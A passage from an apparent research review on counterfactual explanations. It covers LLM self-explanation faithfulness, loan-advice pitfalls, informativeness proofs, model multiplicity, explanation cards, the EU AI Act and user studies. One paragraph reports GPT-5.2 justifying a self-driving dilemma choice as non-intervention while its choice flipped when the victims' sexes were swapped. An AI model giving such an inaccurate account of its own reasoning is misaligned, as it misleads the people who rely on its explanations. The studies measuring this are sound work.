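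Under one prompt, the models had to list the words behind their prediction and then change only those. This prompt produced the highest ESMP in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the prompt makes explanations look more human but reduces their faithfulness, which they measure by how often the prediction changes. Their figures only partly support this, because the prompt changed more predictions than the plain one in 11 of the 20 combinations, and faithfulness fell consistently only for the three largest Qwen models.

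### Real records as test questions

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable evidence from 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models explained their predictions in ordinary prose rather than writing counterfactuals, and the researchers used counterfactuals to test whether the explanations were informative. A second model, the predictor, sees a case and the first model's answer, then predicts the first model's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it.

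The researchers took similar cases from existing datasets because invented ones can be incoherent. When they applied an earlier method that changes one concept at a time, it produced an improbable case of an executive who earns less than $3,000 a month. It also produced two contradictory cases: a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40, and a car that drives through a pedestrian crossing and kills its own passengers while sparing the people on the crossing. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the method fails.

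The researchers paired each case with a record that differs in at most two features, much like Keane and Smyth's good native counterfactuals. Such pairs are rare in raw data, but sorting numbers into broad bands makes the pairs easier to find. The method doesn't fully guarantee realism, because the employee dataset is itself artificial and a program generated the moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. It also skips any case with too few close neighbours, so it leaves out the unusual people for whom plausibility is hardest to judge.

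The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$NSG = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, a rise from 70% to 79% gives 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average. But the benefit depends on the predictor. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15.

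Some explanations were badly wrong. GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. All five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading 5% to 15% of a model's explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although their definition also counts cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

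### Self-knowledge and direct tests

Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation helps simply because it is sensible, by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which suggests that self-knowledge gives a small advantage.

Attempts to train this ability have had mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. The models improved greatly, even on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. But a different model trained on the same examples predicted just as well, so the researchers found no evidence of special access. By contrast, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a trained model's explanations follow changes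 in its own behaviour even when the training examples stay the same. Karvonen and colleagues had less success training models to write free-form explanations, which misled strong predictors with confident, specific counterfactuals that were often false.

Anyone who can query the model can run it on the edited input instead of relying on its self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues automated this with a second model that proposes 5 to 15 experiments for each puzzling behaviour and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. Each investigation costs one or two dollars. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The second model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which left the program as ordinary code, and the error then appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

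## What people wrongly infer and what happens when they act

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses a loan example to show how people misread correct counterfactuals. A bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old woman who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. It advises her to raise the balance to $14,000 and apply again. She plans to increase her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so she would reach the target at 34.

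The bank's statement is true of someone aged 32 who earns $50,000 and has $14,000. When the woman reapplies, she will be 34 and earn $55,000, a combination the counterfactual doesn't cover. Her plan works only if the model gives both applicants the same decision.

### The applicant's assumptions

She assumes that doing more than the bank advised does no harm (monotonicity), so a balance of $20,000 would also win approval. She also assumes that the advice will still hold if something else about her changes, such as her age increasing by two years, which Günther and colleagues call stability of the counterfactual. And she may assume that people with a similar background would get the loan after making the same change, which is stability around the input.

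Let $f$ be the model's score, $t$ the threshold for approval, $x_0$ the query and $x_C$ the counterfactual. For a single counterfactual, monotonicity in feature $j$ means that

$$f(x_C + \lambda e_j) \ge t \quad \text{for every } \lambda \ge 0$$

where $e_j$ is a step of one unit in that feature. The other two properties each require a box, with a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ for every feature:

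$$\text{stability of the counterfactual:}\quad f(x) \ge t \ \text{ for all } l < x < u, \ \text{ with } l < x_C < u$$

$$\text{stability around the input:}\quad f(x) < t \le f(x + x_C - x_0) \ \text{ for all } l < x < u, \ \text{ with } l < x_0 < u$$

All three assumptions can fail when the decision boundary is irregular. Suppose a model ignores income and approves anyone with a balance of at least $30,000, as well as applicants aged 31 or 32 with a balance between $13,000 and $16,000.

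| Who applies | Age | Balance | Decision | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The counterfactual | 32 | $14,000 | Approved | |
| The applicant, after saving more than advised | 32 | $17,000 | Refused | Monotonicity |
| The applicant, two years later | 34 | $14,000 | Refused | Stability of the counterfactual |
| A 35-year-old who had $4,000 and added $10,000 | 35 | $14,000 | Refused | Stability around the input |

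Both kinds of stability technically hold here, because the definitions require only some box, however small. But the applicant needs a box large enough for her plan.

This counterfactual is plausible, since plenty of 32-year-olds have $14,000. The small approved area would also not count as an unsupported region if it contained a single correctly predicted borrower. Conversely, an implausible counterfactual can be dependable. The loan applicant at (−0.2, −1.4) in the earlier example is a one-in-fifty case, but under that linear model the approval holds however much further income rises.

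Günther and colleagues found an irregular decision boundary in a 20-tree random forest trained on Californian census records to predict income. Working more hours than the counterfactual specified could turn the prediction back to "low income". A single decision tree trained on the same data had a regular boundary. Each plot of these boundaries varies two features and holds the rest at their medians, so the plots show that the problem occurs in a standard model but not how often it occurs.

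The third assumption can fail even for the simplest model. If the bank required a balance of $14,000 and nothing else, an applicant with $1,000 who added $10,000 would still be refused.

### A true statement that leaves out the main reason

People may also conclude that the feature in the explanation is the one that counted most against them. *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a 65-year-old whose loan application is rejected mainly because of his age. Being five to ten years younger would have reversed the decision, and so would having $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. A bank that shows only changes people can make would give him the second explanation, and he would probably blame his debts.

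They compare this to a landlord whose building burned quickly because its materials broke fire regulations. It may be true that the fire would not have spread if the tenants had owned less furniture and installed fountains along the walls. But that explanation shifts responsibility from the landlord to the tenants.

A complex model can have thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, so a company can search until it finds a convenient one. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking", comparing it to researchers analysing data in many ways until a result looks significant. They argue that explanations should first help people understand the model, and that impossible changes are then acceptable if the model allows them. But they don't offer a method for finding the main reason for a model's decision. The applicant would also still need the advice about debt if he wanted to reapply.

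*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) explains that US credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, in practice no more than four. Official guidance suggests finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. This can identify a serious deficiency that a counterfactual omits because another change was easier, but it may not show how much would have to change.

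### How much one counterfactual reveals

The applicant's mistakes raise the question of what a counterfactual does tell her about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), Günther, Szabados and colleagues answer it by comparing two sets of models. The first, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, contains every model the bank might be using that agrees with the known decision. The second, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, contains those that also agree with the explanation. An explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first:

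$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

Here $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels. To calculate it, one draws $n$ random cases $x_i$, gives each a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and finds the model in the set that matches the labels best:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

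The explanation therefore has to exclude so many models that the rest can no longer fit random labels as well as the full set could.

Suppose balance is the only feature, and balances are spread evenly between 0 and 20 thousand dollars. Each model outputs +1 for approval or −1 for refusal, and the bank refused an applicant with 4 thousand. With $n = 1$, the complexity is the share of balances for which some remaining models approve and others refuse.

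| Models the bank might use | Knowing only the refusal at 4 | Also knowing that 14 gets approval | Also knowing that 14 is the nearest approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff, with approval above it | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Any rule at all | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

If the bank uses a single cutoff, someone who learns that a balance of 14 is approved can infer that every higher balance is approved too. If the bank might use any rule, they can infer nothing about balances other than exactly 14, and a random applicant has no chance of having exactly that balance.

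The third column corresponds to what Günther and colleagues call a weak counterfactual, which is any input with a different prediction. The last column corresponds to a strong counterfactual, which is the nearest such input. If $v$ is the smallest change that alters the prediction, every input closer to the query than $\lVert v \rVert$ must keep the original class. They prove three results, under mild conditions on how the data are distributed:

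- **Proposition 18.** Weak counterfactuals are not informative if the model could be any decision tree of unlimited depth, any continuous function or any differentiable function.
- **Proposition 19.** Weak counterfactuals are informative if the model is a tree of depth at most $K$ and $n$ is at least $2^K - 1$. They are also informative if the model's score has a known limit on how fast it can change and the explanation includes the counterfactual's score.
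- **Proposition 20.** Strong counterfactuals are informative even for the large sets of models in Proposition 18.

The result on shallow trees arises because they have few leaves, the boxes to which they assign predictions. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves. The query occupies one and the counterfactual another, which leaves six for fitting everything else. The limit on how fast the score can change instead guarantees approval near the counterfactual. If approval requires a score of at least 0, the counterfactual scores 0.2 and the score can change by at most 0.1 per thousand dollars, then every balance within two thousand dollars of the counterfactual also gets approval.

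These results concern whether an explanation carries any information, not how much it carries or whether a person can use it. Even a strong counterfactual gives the applicant little support for her plan. She can infer from it that every balance below 14 thousand leads to refusal, but she can't infer what happens at 17 thousand, because the guarantee covers the area around the query and not the area she wants to reach.

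The 2026 paper adds that, for any continuous model, a counterfactual is informative if it comes with a box of either kind, and uninformative otherwise. Monotonicity in a single feature is not enough, because it describes the model only along a line, and a random case almost never falls exactly on that line.

This only seems to contradict Proposition 20, because the two results assume the recipient knows different things. Proposition 20 assumes she knows that the counterfactual is the nearest one, while the later theorem assumes she knows only that it gets approval. The nearest counterfactual has no such box, since any box around it contains inputs slightly closer to the query, which the model rejects. A bank that wants to offer stability therefore has to move the counterfactual some way past the boundary, which means asking for a larger change.

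### What a plausibility constraint gives up

A plausible counterfactual is usually not the nearest one, so the guarantee in Proposition 20 doesn't apply to it, at least in its original form. In the example with income and spending, the nearest flip for the applicant at (−1, −1) is (−0.2, −1.4), which is 0.89 away. If the bank considers only the most typical 90% of combinations, measured by Mahalanobis distance, the nearest permitted flip is (0.06, −0.88), which is 1.07 away. The applicant can't conclude that the model refuses everyone less than 1.07 away, because it approves the point at (−0.2, −1.4).

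If the search is exact, a narrower guarantee still holds. The model rejects every *plausible* input that is closer to the query than the counterfactual is, so the only exceptions are unusual cases. By the reasoning behind Proposition 20, this is informative as long as some real people fall within the plausible area near the query. But the recipient has to know where the bank draws the line between plausible and implausible, or she has only a weak counterfactual.

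Most methods for finding plausible counterfactuals don't guarantee the closest one. REVISE can stop too early or miss a closer solution, and FACE does not minimize the distance from the query. Ordinary searches have a similar problem. Günther and colleagues write that practical implementations never guarantee a strong counterfactual. This is slightly overstated, because integer programming can find the closest counterfactual for a linear classifier.

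The extra distance can also exceed a published theoretical bound. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, state that with a perfect generative model, a counterfactual supported by data is less than twice as far from the original input as the nearest counterfactual. But their search finds the closest realistic input without requiring it to change the prediction, and the bound can fail once that is required. If income and spending were always equal, the nearest realistic flip in the loan example would be (1, 1), at a distance of 2.83, more than three times the distance to the nearest flip.

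### Advice that changes more than one feature

Barocas and colleagues list four assumptions that people make when they use counterfactuals as advice:

1. A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the real world.
2. The training data are enough to put different features on a common scale.
3. The advice can ignore decisions in other parts of a person's life.
4. The model stays the same over time, is monotonic and has only two possible outcomes.

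An applicant can make the change a counterfactual describes and still be refused if the same action affects other features. Suppose a bank adds an applicant's income in thousands to twice her years in her current job and approves scores of at least 60. An applicant with an income of 50 and three years in the job scores 56, so the counterfactual is an income of 54. If she takes a new job that pays 56, her years in the job fall to zero, her score is still 56 and the bank refuses her again. If she stays another year and gets a raise of 2, she scores 52 + 8 = 60 and gets the loan.

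A plausibility check would not catch this, because many people earn 54 thousand and have spent three years in their job. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh mention a starker medical case, advice to gain weight and lower one's body mass index. An adult whose height is fixed cannot do both.

Scaling each feature by its spread in the data is a problem because the spread does not show how hard the feature is to change. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who could qualify for a loan with either $5,000 more income or six more months in their job. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, it makes more sense to wait. If they need the loan now and could change jobs immediately, raising their income may be the better choice. The difficulty of a change also depends on things that no dataset includes. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh point out that advice to cut "non-essential" spending might mean giving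 up church donations or family gatherings that matter a great deal to someone.

Counterfactual explanations can give very bad advice, as a comparison on a real credit dataset shows. Pawelczyk and colleagues applied three methods to the case of a 36-year-old with three dependants who was refused credit. Growing Spheres looks for the nearest point where the decision changes, the integer program finds low-cost changes to the inputs of a linear model, and the autoencoder method keeps its counterfactuals close to the data.

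| Feature | Now | Growing Spheres | Integer program | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments 30–59 days late | 3 | 2.77 | 2 | 0 |
| Payments 60–89 days late | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| Payments over 90 days late | 4 | 4.08 | 4 | 0 |
| Real-estate loans | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 2,700 | 2,699.92 | 2,700 | 2,753.82 |

Nobody can have −0.13 loans. The integer program's values are all possible, but to reach them the applicant would have to pay two instalments at least 60 days late. Pawelczyk and colleagues prefer the third answer because it is consistent. It describes a believable borrower, but one without the seven late payments already on this applicant's record. They treated the late-payment counts as changeable, although the applicant could only wait for those payments to drop off the record.

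### When the bank changes its model

The bank may replace its model before an applicant has finished following the advice. It may also have chosen the original model almost arbitrarily, because developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals. This is known as model multiplicity, and ordinary counterfactuals often don't remain valid across such models. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, calls a counterfactual robust to model multiplicity if it remains valid under a chosen set of these models.

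The loan example suggests why plausible counterfactuals might do better under a different model. A rival model that ignores spending and approves anyone with an income of at least 0.845 would approve the same share of applicants as the bank's model, about 20%, and the two would agree on roughly 92% of people. The nearest point that flips the bank's decision has an income of −0.2, which is 1.05 below the rival's cutoff. The most typical point on the bank's boundary has an income of 0.79, only 0.06 below it. The models agree best where most people are, so a typical counterfactual needs only a small margin past the bank's boundary to satisfy both, though without that margin the rival would still reject it.

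Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on two credit datasets. They generated counterfactuals for one model and counted how many stayed valid under other models whose error rates were within about five percentage points of the first model's. Some comparisons used two models of the same type, and others switched between linear models and random forests. The autoencoder method's counterfactuals survived more often than those of Growing Spheres and the integer program in every comparison except the switch from a random forest to a linear model on the home-loan data. Its counterfactuals also required larger changes on both datasets.

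This makes the result hard to interpret, since a counterfactual that moves farther may survive because it lies deeper inside the approved region, whether or not the data there are dense. A fairer test would move the nearest counterfactuals equally far past the decision boundary before comparing them. According to *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), later work found that lying on the data manifold may not be enough to make a counterfactual robust.

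More recent results from Tan and colleagues help to separate the effects of distance and density. They compared their density-guided generator, DensityFlow, with CeFlow, which also models the data distribution but does not explicitly avoid sparse regions. They applied CeFlow to a single neural network and tested the resulting counterfactuals on seven different classifiers. The full version of DensityFlow learns from the outputs of those seven classifiers, so the last column shows a version without that advantage.

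| Dataset | Distance, CeFlow | Validity, CeFlow | Distance, DensityFlow | Validity, DensityFlow | Validity, DensityFlow without the classifiers' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 3.96 | 69% | 1.60 | 90% | 77% |
| COMPAS (defendants) | 1.00 | 39% | 1.18 | 73% | 70% |
| HELOC (home loans) | 2.71 | 54% | 1.81 | 76% | 73% |
| Blood (donors) | 1.56 | 41% | 1.53 | 66% | 53% |

Moving farther is not enough, since CeFlow moved more than twice as far on Adult and did worse. Modelling the data is not enough either. The results are consistent with density helping, and so is DensityFlow's lower validity without its density term. But Tan and colleagues don't report distances for that version, so part of the drop could come from smaller changes. Even in the best results, many people would get advice that another reasonable model would reject. On COMPAS, more than a quarter of the checks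 failed.

A developer can also aim for robustness directly. The ROAR method searches for the closest counterfactual that remains valid under the worst of a range of changes to the model. It needs no density estimate, but it protects only against changes the developer anticipated.

Pawelczyk and colleagues call the extra effort needed to satisfy a new model the "cost of negative surprise". Their upper limit on the total effort of satisfying both the old and new models depends partly on how differently the two score the people whom at least one of them rejects. The limit doesn't depend directly on overall accuracy, so a bank can't reassure its customers by pointing out that the new model is just as accurate. In 2020 the researchers knew of no legal framework for people whose advice takes more effort to carry out after such a change.

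### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that banks attach an explanation card to each counterfactual, showing how far applicants can rely on the advice. Their main example uses a decision tree trained on German credit records. The bank advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice remains valid as long as she has more than 100 marks in savings and does not open a checking account. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependants might. The card also extends the advice to similar applicants under 26.5 years old.

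This information is easy to get from a decision tree. Each leaf is a box, so the leaf that contains the counterfactual is a region of stability. To find the region of stability around the input, the developer shifts that box back by the recommended change and keeps the part that overlaps with the input's own leaf. Suppose a tree approves balances of $13,000 or more and the advice is to go from $4,000 to $14,000. The shifted box starts at $3,000, so everyone with a balance of at least $3,000 but less than $13,000 would get the loan by adding $10,000.

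A second card, for a tree that predicts income, recommends a master's degree and 32 working hours a week instead of 25. It is valid only for education up to a master's degree, so someone who went on to a doctorate could lose the favourable prediction. Few people would guess this from the counterfactual alone. The limit may be stricter than necessary, because a neighbouring leaf could also give the favourable prediction.

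The cards also have gaps. The first card mentions age only in connection with similar applicants and covers other changes with a general warning. A 26-year-old who needs a year to save the money can't tell whether turning 27 will affect the decision, although getting older was one of the changes that made the original explanation misleading.

Random forests are a harder case for counterfactual cards. A forest's output is constant within any region where one leaf from each tree overlaps, so a box around the counterfactual usually exists, but with hundreds of trees it may be tiny. A card would at least show this. Günther and colleagues built their cards only for single decision trees and used the forest for illustration, so they have not shown how useful the cards would be for the models where they are most needed.

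A large box also does not make a counterfactual plausible, because a tree's leaves can extend far beyond the data. So the most reassuring card could accompany a counterfactual unlike any real applicant, unless the bank separately reports how close the counterfactual is to the data. A card does not show what side effects an action would have, and the bank can still change its model. Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether the cards reduce misinterpretation.

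### Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act

Günther and colleagues suggest that the cards could help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act, which has separate rules for providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A software company could, for example, include a card in the information it gives a bank.

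Under Article 86, a person affected by a deployer's decision can ask for an explanation if the decision was based on certain high-risk systems and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The deployer must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A counterfactual alone may not meet this standard, since it does not describe the system's role and can omit the main reason, as in the case of the 65-year-old. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

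After an amendment in 2026, the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 13, apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in the products covered by Annex I. These dates should not be assumed for Article 86, which is outside that group and for which Günther and colleagues give no date.

Technical standards for the high-risk requirements are still being developed, and companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the law. It is not yet clear whether the standards will include explanation cards. EU data protection law already requires some form of explanation for fully automated decisions, and Günther and colleagues cite the EU Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet* on this requirement.

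## What experiments with people have found

Experiments have not yet shown that implausible counterfactuals harm the people who receive them, mainly because hardly any have tested this. A test would have to vary how plausible the explanations are and measure what people understand or do. Most studies instead compare counterfactuals with no explanation at all, or ask people how satisfied they are.

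### Few tests, and scores nobody has checked

A 2021 survey by Keane and colleagues found that 36 of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations (31%) included a user study. Delaney and colleagues later gave the total as 127, which does not match the 31%. Among 100 papers that proposed a method, 25 tested it on people and seven compared it with a rival method. Keane and colleagues also say that many of the user studies had too few participants or used unsuitable statistics.

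Without such tests, developers rely on computed plausibility, a score such as distance or density, and assume that it matches felt plausibility, which is how plausible a person finds the case. Yet even a house with a fractional number of rooms can count as close to the query on a distance measure. Keane and colleagues object to using distance from the query as a measure of plausibility. They knew of no ratings study showing that people find closer counterfactuals more plausible. No one had established how close is close enough, or which of the many distance formulas best matches human judgement.

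Keane and colleagues list it as an open question whether people can spot a counterfactual that lies outside the data distribution.

Psychologists also use "plausible" in several ways, so their research doesn't settle the matter. Keane and colleagues stress that plausibility depends on what a person knows about the subject. Other researchers have found that people judge an imagined alternative more plausible the more it resembles what happened. By that standard, the nearest counterfactual could feel the most plausible even if no real case is like it.

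### Feeding aliens

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested whether people learn more from plausible counterfactuals than from the closest ones. They knew of no earlier user study that had directly examined the benefits of a plausibility constraint, and they expected the constraint to help.

Participants looked after a pack of aliens in an online game. In each of 12 rounds, they chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grew or shrank depending on the diet. After every second round, the game showed them what they could have chosen to get a better result. One group saw the counterfactual closest to their own choice, while the other saw only diets from the model's training data, which Kuhl and colleagues treated as plausible.

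In the game, more of plant 2 made the pack grow faster, but only if the diet also had one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 had no effect.

Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. They excluded 26 for rushing, failing attention checks or repeating the same answers, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

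Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the group shown the closest counterfactuals built up larger packs late in the game. The difference between the groups changed significantly over the rounds (p = .017), although their averages over the whole game did not differ significantly (p = .112). The questionnaire afterwards showed no significant differences.

| Measure | Closest | From training data | p-value |
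|---|---|---|---|
| Plants correctly judged when naming the relevant ones (out of 5) | 2.85 | 3.21 | .255 |
| Plants correctly judged when naming the irrelevant ones (out of 5) | 3.13 | 3.18 | .643 |
| Feedback helped to increase the pack (average rating) | 3.70 | 3.64 | .968 |
| Feedback was usable (average rating) | 3.78 | 3.61 | .513 |
| Feedback would help others (average rating) | 3.75 | 3.65 | .631 |

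Guessing would give 2.5 correct answers out of 5 on average. When participants named the relevant plants, only the plausible group did significantly better than that (p = .005, against .331 for the closest group). The direct comparison between the groups was not significant, so this doesn't show that the plausible group understood the rule better. But it makes it harder to argue that the closest group did better overall because they had worked out which plants mattered.

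### How strong the late advantage is

The follow-up tests found differences in rounds 11 and 12, but the printed statistics appear to contain an error. For round 11, Kuhl and colleagues give t = 4.040, p = .012 and a difference of 0.693 standard deviations. For round 12, they give t = 2.530, p < .001 and a difference of 1.101 standard deviations. The t-value is the difference divided by its standard error, so the larger t should go with the smaller p-value and the larger difference. Swapping the two t-values would make the figures consistent.

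Kuhl and colleagues say that they corrected all their follow-up tests for multiple comparisons, but .012 is the uncorrected p-value for t = 2.530. Correcting for 12 rounds would raise it to about .14, which is not significant. The difference in round 12 would still be significant after this correction.

Pack size is also an imperfect measure of what a player has learned by a given round, because growth compounds. If two players choose equally good diets in round 12 and both packs grow by half, one might go from 100 aliens to 150 and the other from 20 to 30. The gap between them comes entirely from earlier rounds. A few very successful players can also raise a group's average a lot.

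The exclusions add some doubt about the result. If each group started with 50 people, as the recruitment figures indicate, Kuhl and colleagues removed 10 from the closest group and 16 from the other. They call for larger studies to confirm the result because the effect was small.

### Why the game does not test implausible explanations

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that novices did not know what aliens normally eat, so a diet from the training data could not seem more likely to them than any other. The closest counterfactuals may have felt more plausible because they resembled the player's own choice. This is only a hypothesis, because the questionnaire did not ask how plausible the counterfactuals seemed. Kuhl and colleagues also mention that narrowly missing a better result may motivate people, and that larger changes may be harder to take in.

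The number of changes in a counterfactual may matter more than its plausibility. If a player chooses only five leaves of plant 2, adding one leaf of plant 4 would fix the diet and show exactly what was missing. A good diet from the training data might also include plants 1 and 3, and then the player couldn't tell which addition helped. The party guest who hears about a woman who drank more slowly and on a full stomach has the same problem.

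A more basic reason the game provides little evidence about implausible counterfactuals is that the diets missing from the model's training data were no stranger than the ones in it. Kuhl and colleagues built the full dataset from every combination of plants, each repeated 100 times, and then trained the model on a sample small enough to contain at most a third of the combinations, so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. In a bank's records, by contrast, nineteen-year-olds with thirty years of repayments are missing because they can't exist.

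The experiment therefore measured the disadvantage of restricting explanations to recorded cases when unrecorded ones are just as reasonable. Kuhl and colleagues acknowledge that every change in the game was possible and that the plants were independent of one another, neither of which is usually true in real life. They limit their conclusions to novices exploring an unfamiliar system.

### What people draw when they explain an error

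Delaney and colleagues studied people who knew the subject. They showed participants images that a neural network had misclassified and asked them to edit each one so that the network would label it correctly. For example, a participant might see a handwritten 5, learn that the network had labeled it a 3, and then add or erase parts of the image.

In the main experiment, 42 computer science students edited images of 50 misclassified digits. Half could edit freely, and half were told to make the smallest possible changes. A pilot with five students used 30 quick sketches of objects such as helicopters and pizzas. The researchers averaged the edited versions of each image and compared the result with counterfactuals from four algorithms.

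People made significantly larger changes to the images than CEM, VLK and the method of Wachter and colleagues did. Only REVISE, which redraws the whole image, made changes about as large as people's or larger. Students told to make minimal edits changed less than the other participants, but still more than the algorithms designed for small changes. In the pilot, the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom. People corrected this by drawing rotor blades, while the algorithms altered a few pixels or found no answer.

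The researchers also scored how typical the edited digits were of the correct class.

| Source of the digit | Network's confidence (higher is better) | Reconstruction ratio (lower is better) | Outlier score (higher is better) | Use as training examples (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 42.7% |
| CEM | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 43.2% |
| VLK | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 49.3% |
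| REVISE | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 45.8% |
| People | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 50.1% |

The reconstruction ratio compares how well two autoencoders rebuild the image, one trained on the correct class and one on the class the network wrongly predicted. The outlier score is a version of the local outlier factor. The last column shows how well a simple classifier trained on these images performs relative to one trained on carefully chosen real digits.

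The digits people produced did clearly better than the algorithms' digits on the network's confidence and slightly better on two other measures. They were also closer to prototypes, which are real images chosen to represent the class. But they ranked below the digits from REVISE and VLK on the outlier score. A developer who used that score alone would conclude that REVISE produces more plausible digits than people do.

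Averaging the edited images doesn't account for the finding that people make large changes, because the average image can't be farther from the original than the individual edits are on average. But averaging smooths out individual quirks, which could make people's digits look more typical than any one person's drawing.

The task may also have encouraged large edits. As described, the procedure gave participants no way to check how the network would classify an edited image, so they couldn't tell when they had changed it enough, and the safest choice was to draw an unmistakable 5.

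### Whether the two studies conflict

Delaney and colleagues studied counterfactuals that people drew themselves, and concluded that people prefer counterfactuals based on prototypes to minimal changes. Their participants never judged an algorithm's counterfactuals, so the drawings are only indirect evidence of what people would prefer to receive. Kuhl and colleagues instead measured how well people performed after reading an algorithm's counterfactuals, and found that they did better with minimal changes.

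The participants also differed in what they knew, because people already know what a 5 looks like but not what aliens eat. Someone who knows the subject can use that knowledge to build a typical example, but a novice has to find out which features matter, and a single small change makes that easier.

The two results are compatible, partly because the experiments used different media. One extra leaf is a small change that any player can see, but a small change to an image may be invisible, as with the altered revolver.

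### When people compare realistic and unrealistic cases

Williams and colleagues came closer to a direct test in 2024. Each participant, recruited on Mechanical Turk, chose the more satisfying of two explanations 12 times. The explanations came from three methods: DiCE, which the researchers labelled "implausible"; FACE, which they labelled "strictly plausible"; and their own method, which falls in between. They expected people to like FACE best and DiCE least.

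| Dataset | Comparisons | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer (artificial) | 481 | DiCE preferred to FACE (p = .014) |
| German credit | 430 | No significant preference |
| Adult (census) | 573 | No significant preference, slight lean towards FACE over DiCE (p = .084) |

The only significant result went against the prediction, but it is weak. There were nine comparisons (three pairs of methods on three datasets), and if they were independent, the chance that at least one would reach p = .014 by luck is about 12%. The researchers' test also assumes that people's choices were independent, which they were not, because each person made several.

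In their comments, people often said they wanted more changes. In the German credit data, people gave more detail as the reason for 28 of the 430 choices, and fewer changes as the reason for only two. Others disliked particular changes, such as having to live with anxiety or peer pressure, regardless of how well these fitted the data.

Some participants noticed unrealistic cases, including an explanation that involved working 99 hours a week. But one participant found a real case implausible. FACE returns real records, and the participant objected to one of its counterfactuals because it gave a doctorate to someone in tech support, remarking that "that degree probably isn't necessary".

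Some evidence also suggests that people can tell more realistic counterfactuals from less realistic ones. Delaney and colleagues report that Förster and colleagues asked participants to rate counterfactuals for realism, typicality and suitability, and that Förster's method scored higher than Wachter's on all three. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) adds that people found counterfactuals from Förster's method more realistic than ones made from randomly drawn values. These ratings show that people notice a difference, but not that the less realistic counterfactuals misled them.

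In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) deliberately included bad explanations among the 30 scenarios they showed to 206 people. Some had values outside the data distribution, and some had linked features, such as study hours and grades, moving in opposite directions. Average satisfaction ranged from 1.4 to 5.2 on a six-point scale, so people did distinguish between scenarios. But the scenarios also varied in fairness, completeness and complexity, and ratings of most qualities rose and fell together, so a low score can't be attributed to implausibility alone.

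In a follow-up study, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) found that feasibility and trust best predicted satisfaction. Trust meant believing that the changes would bring about the desired outcome. Feasibility meant that the suggested actions were "practical, realistic to implement and actionable", so a low rating could mean either that the case was unlikely or that the person couldn't make the change.

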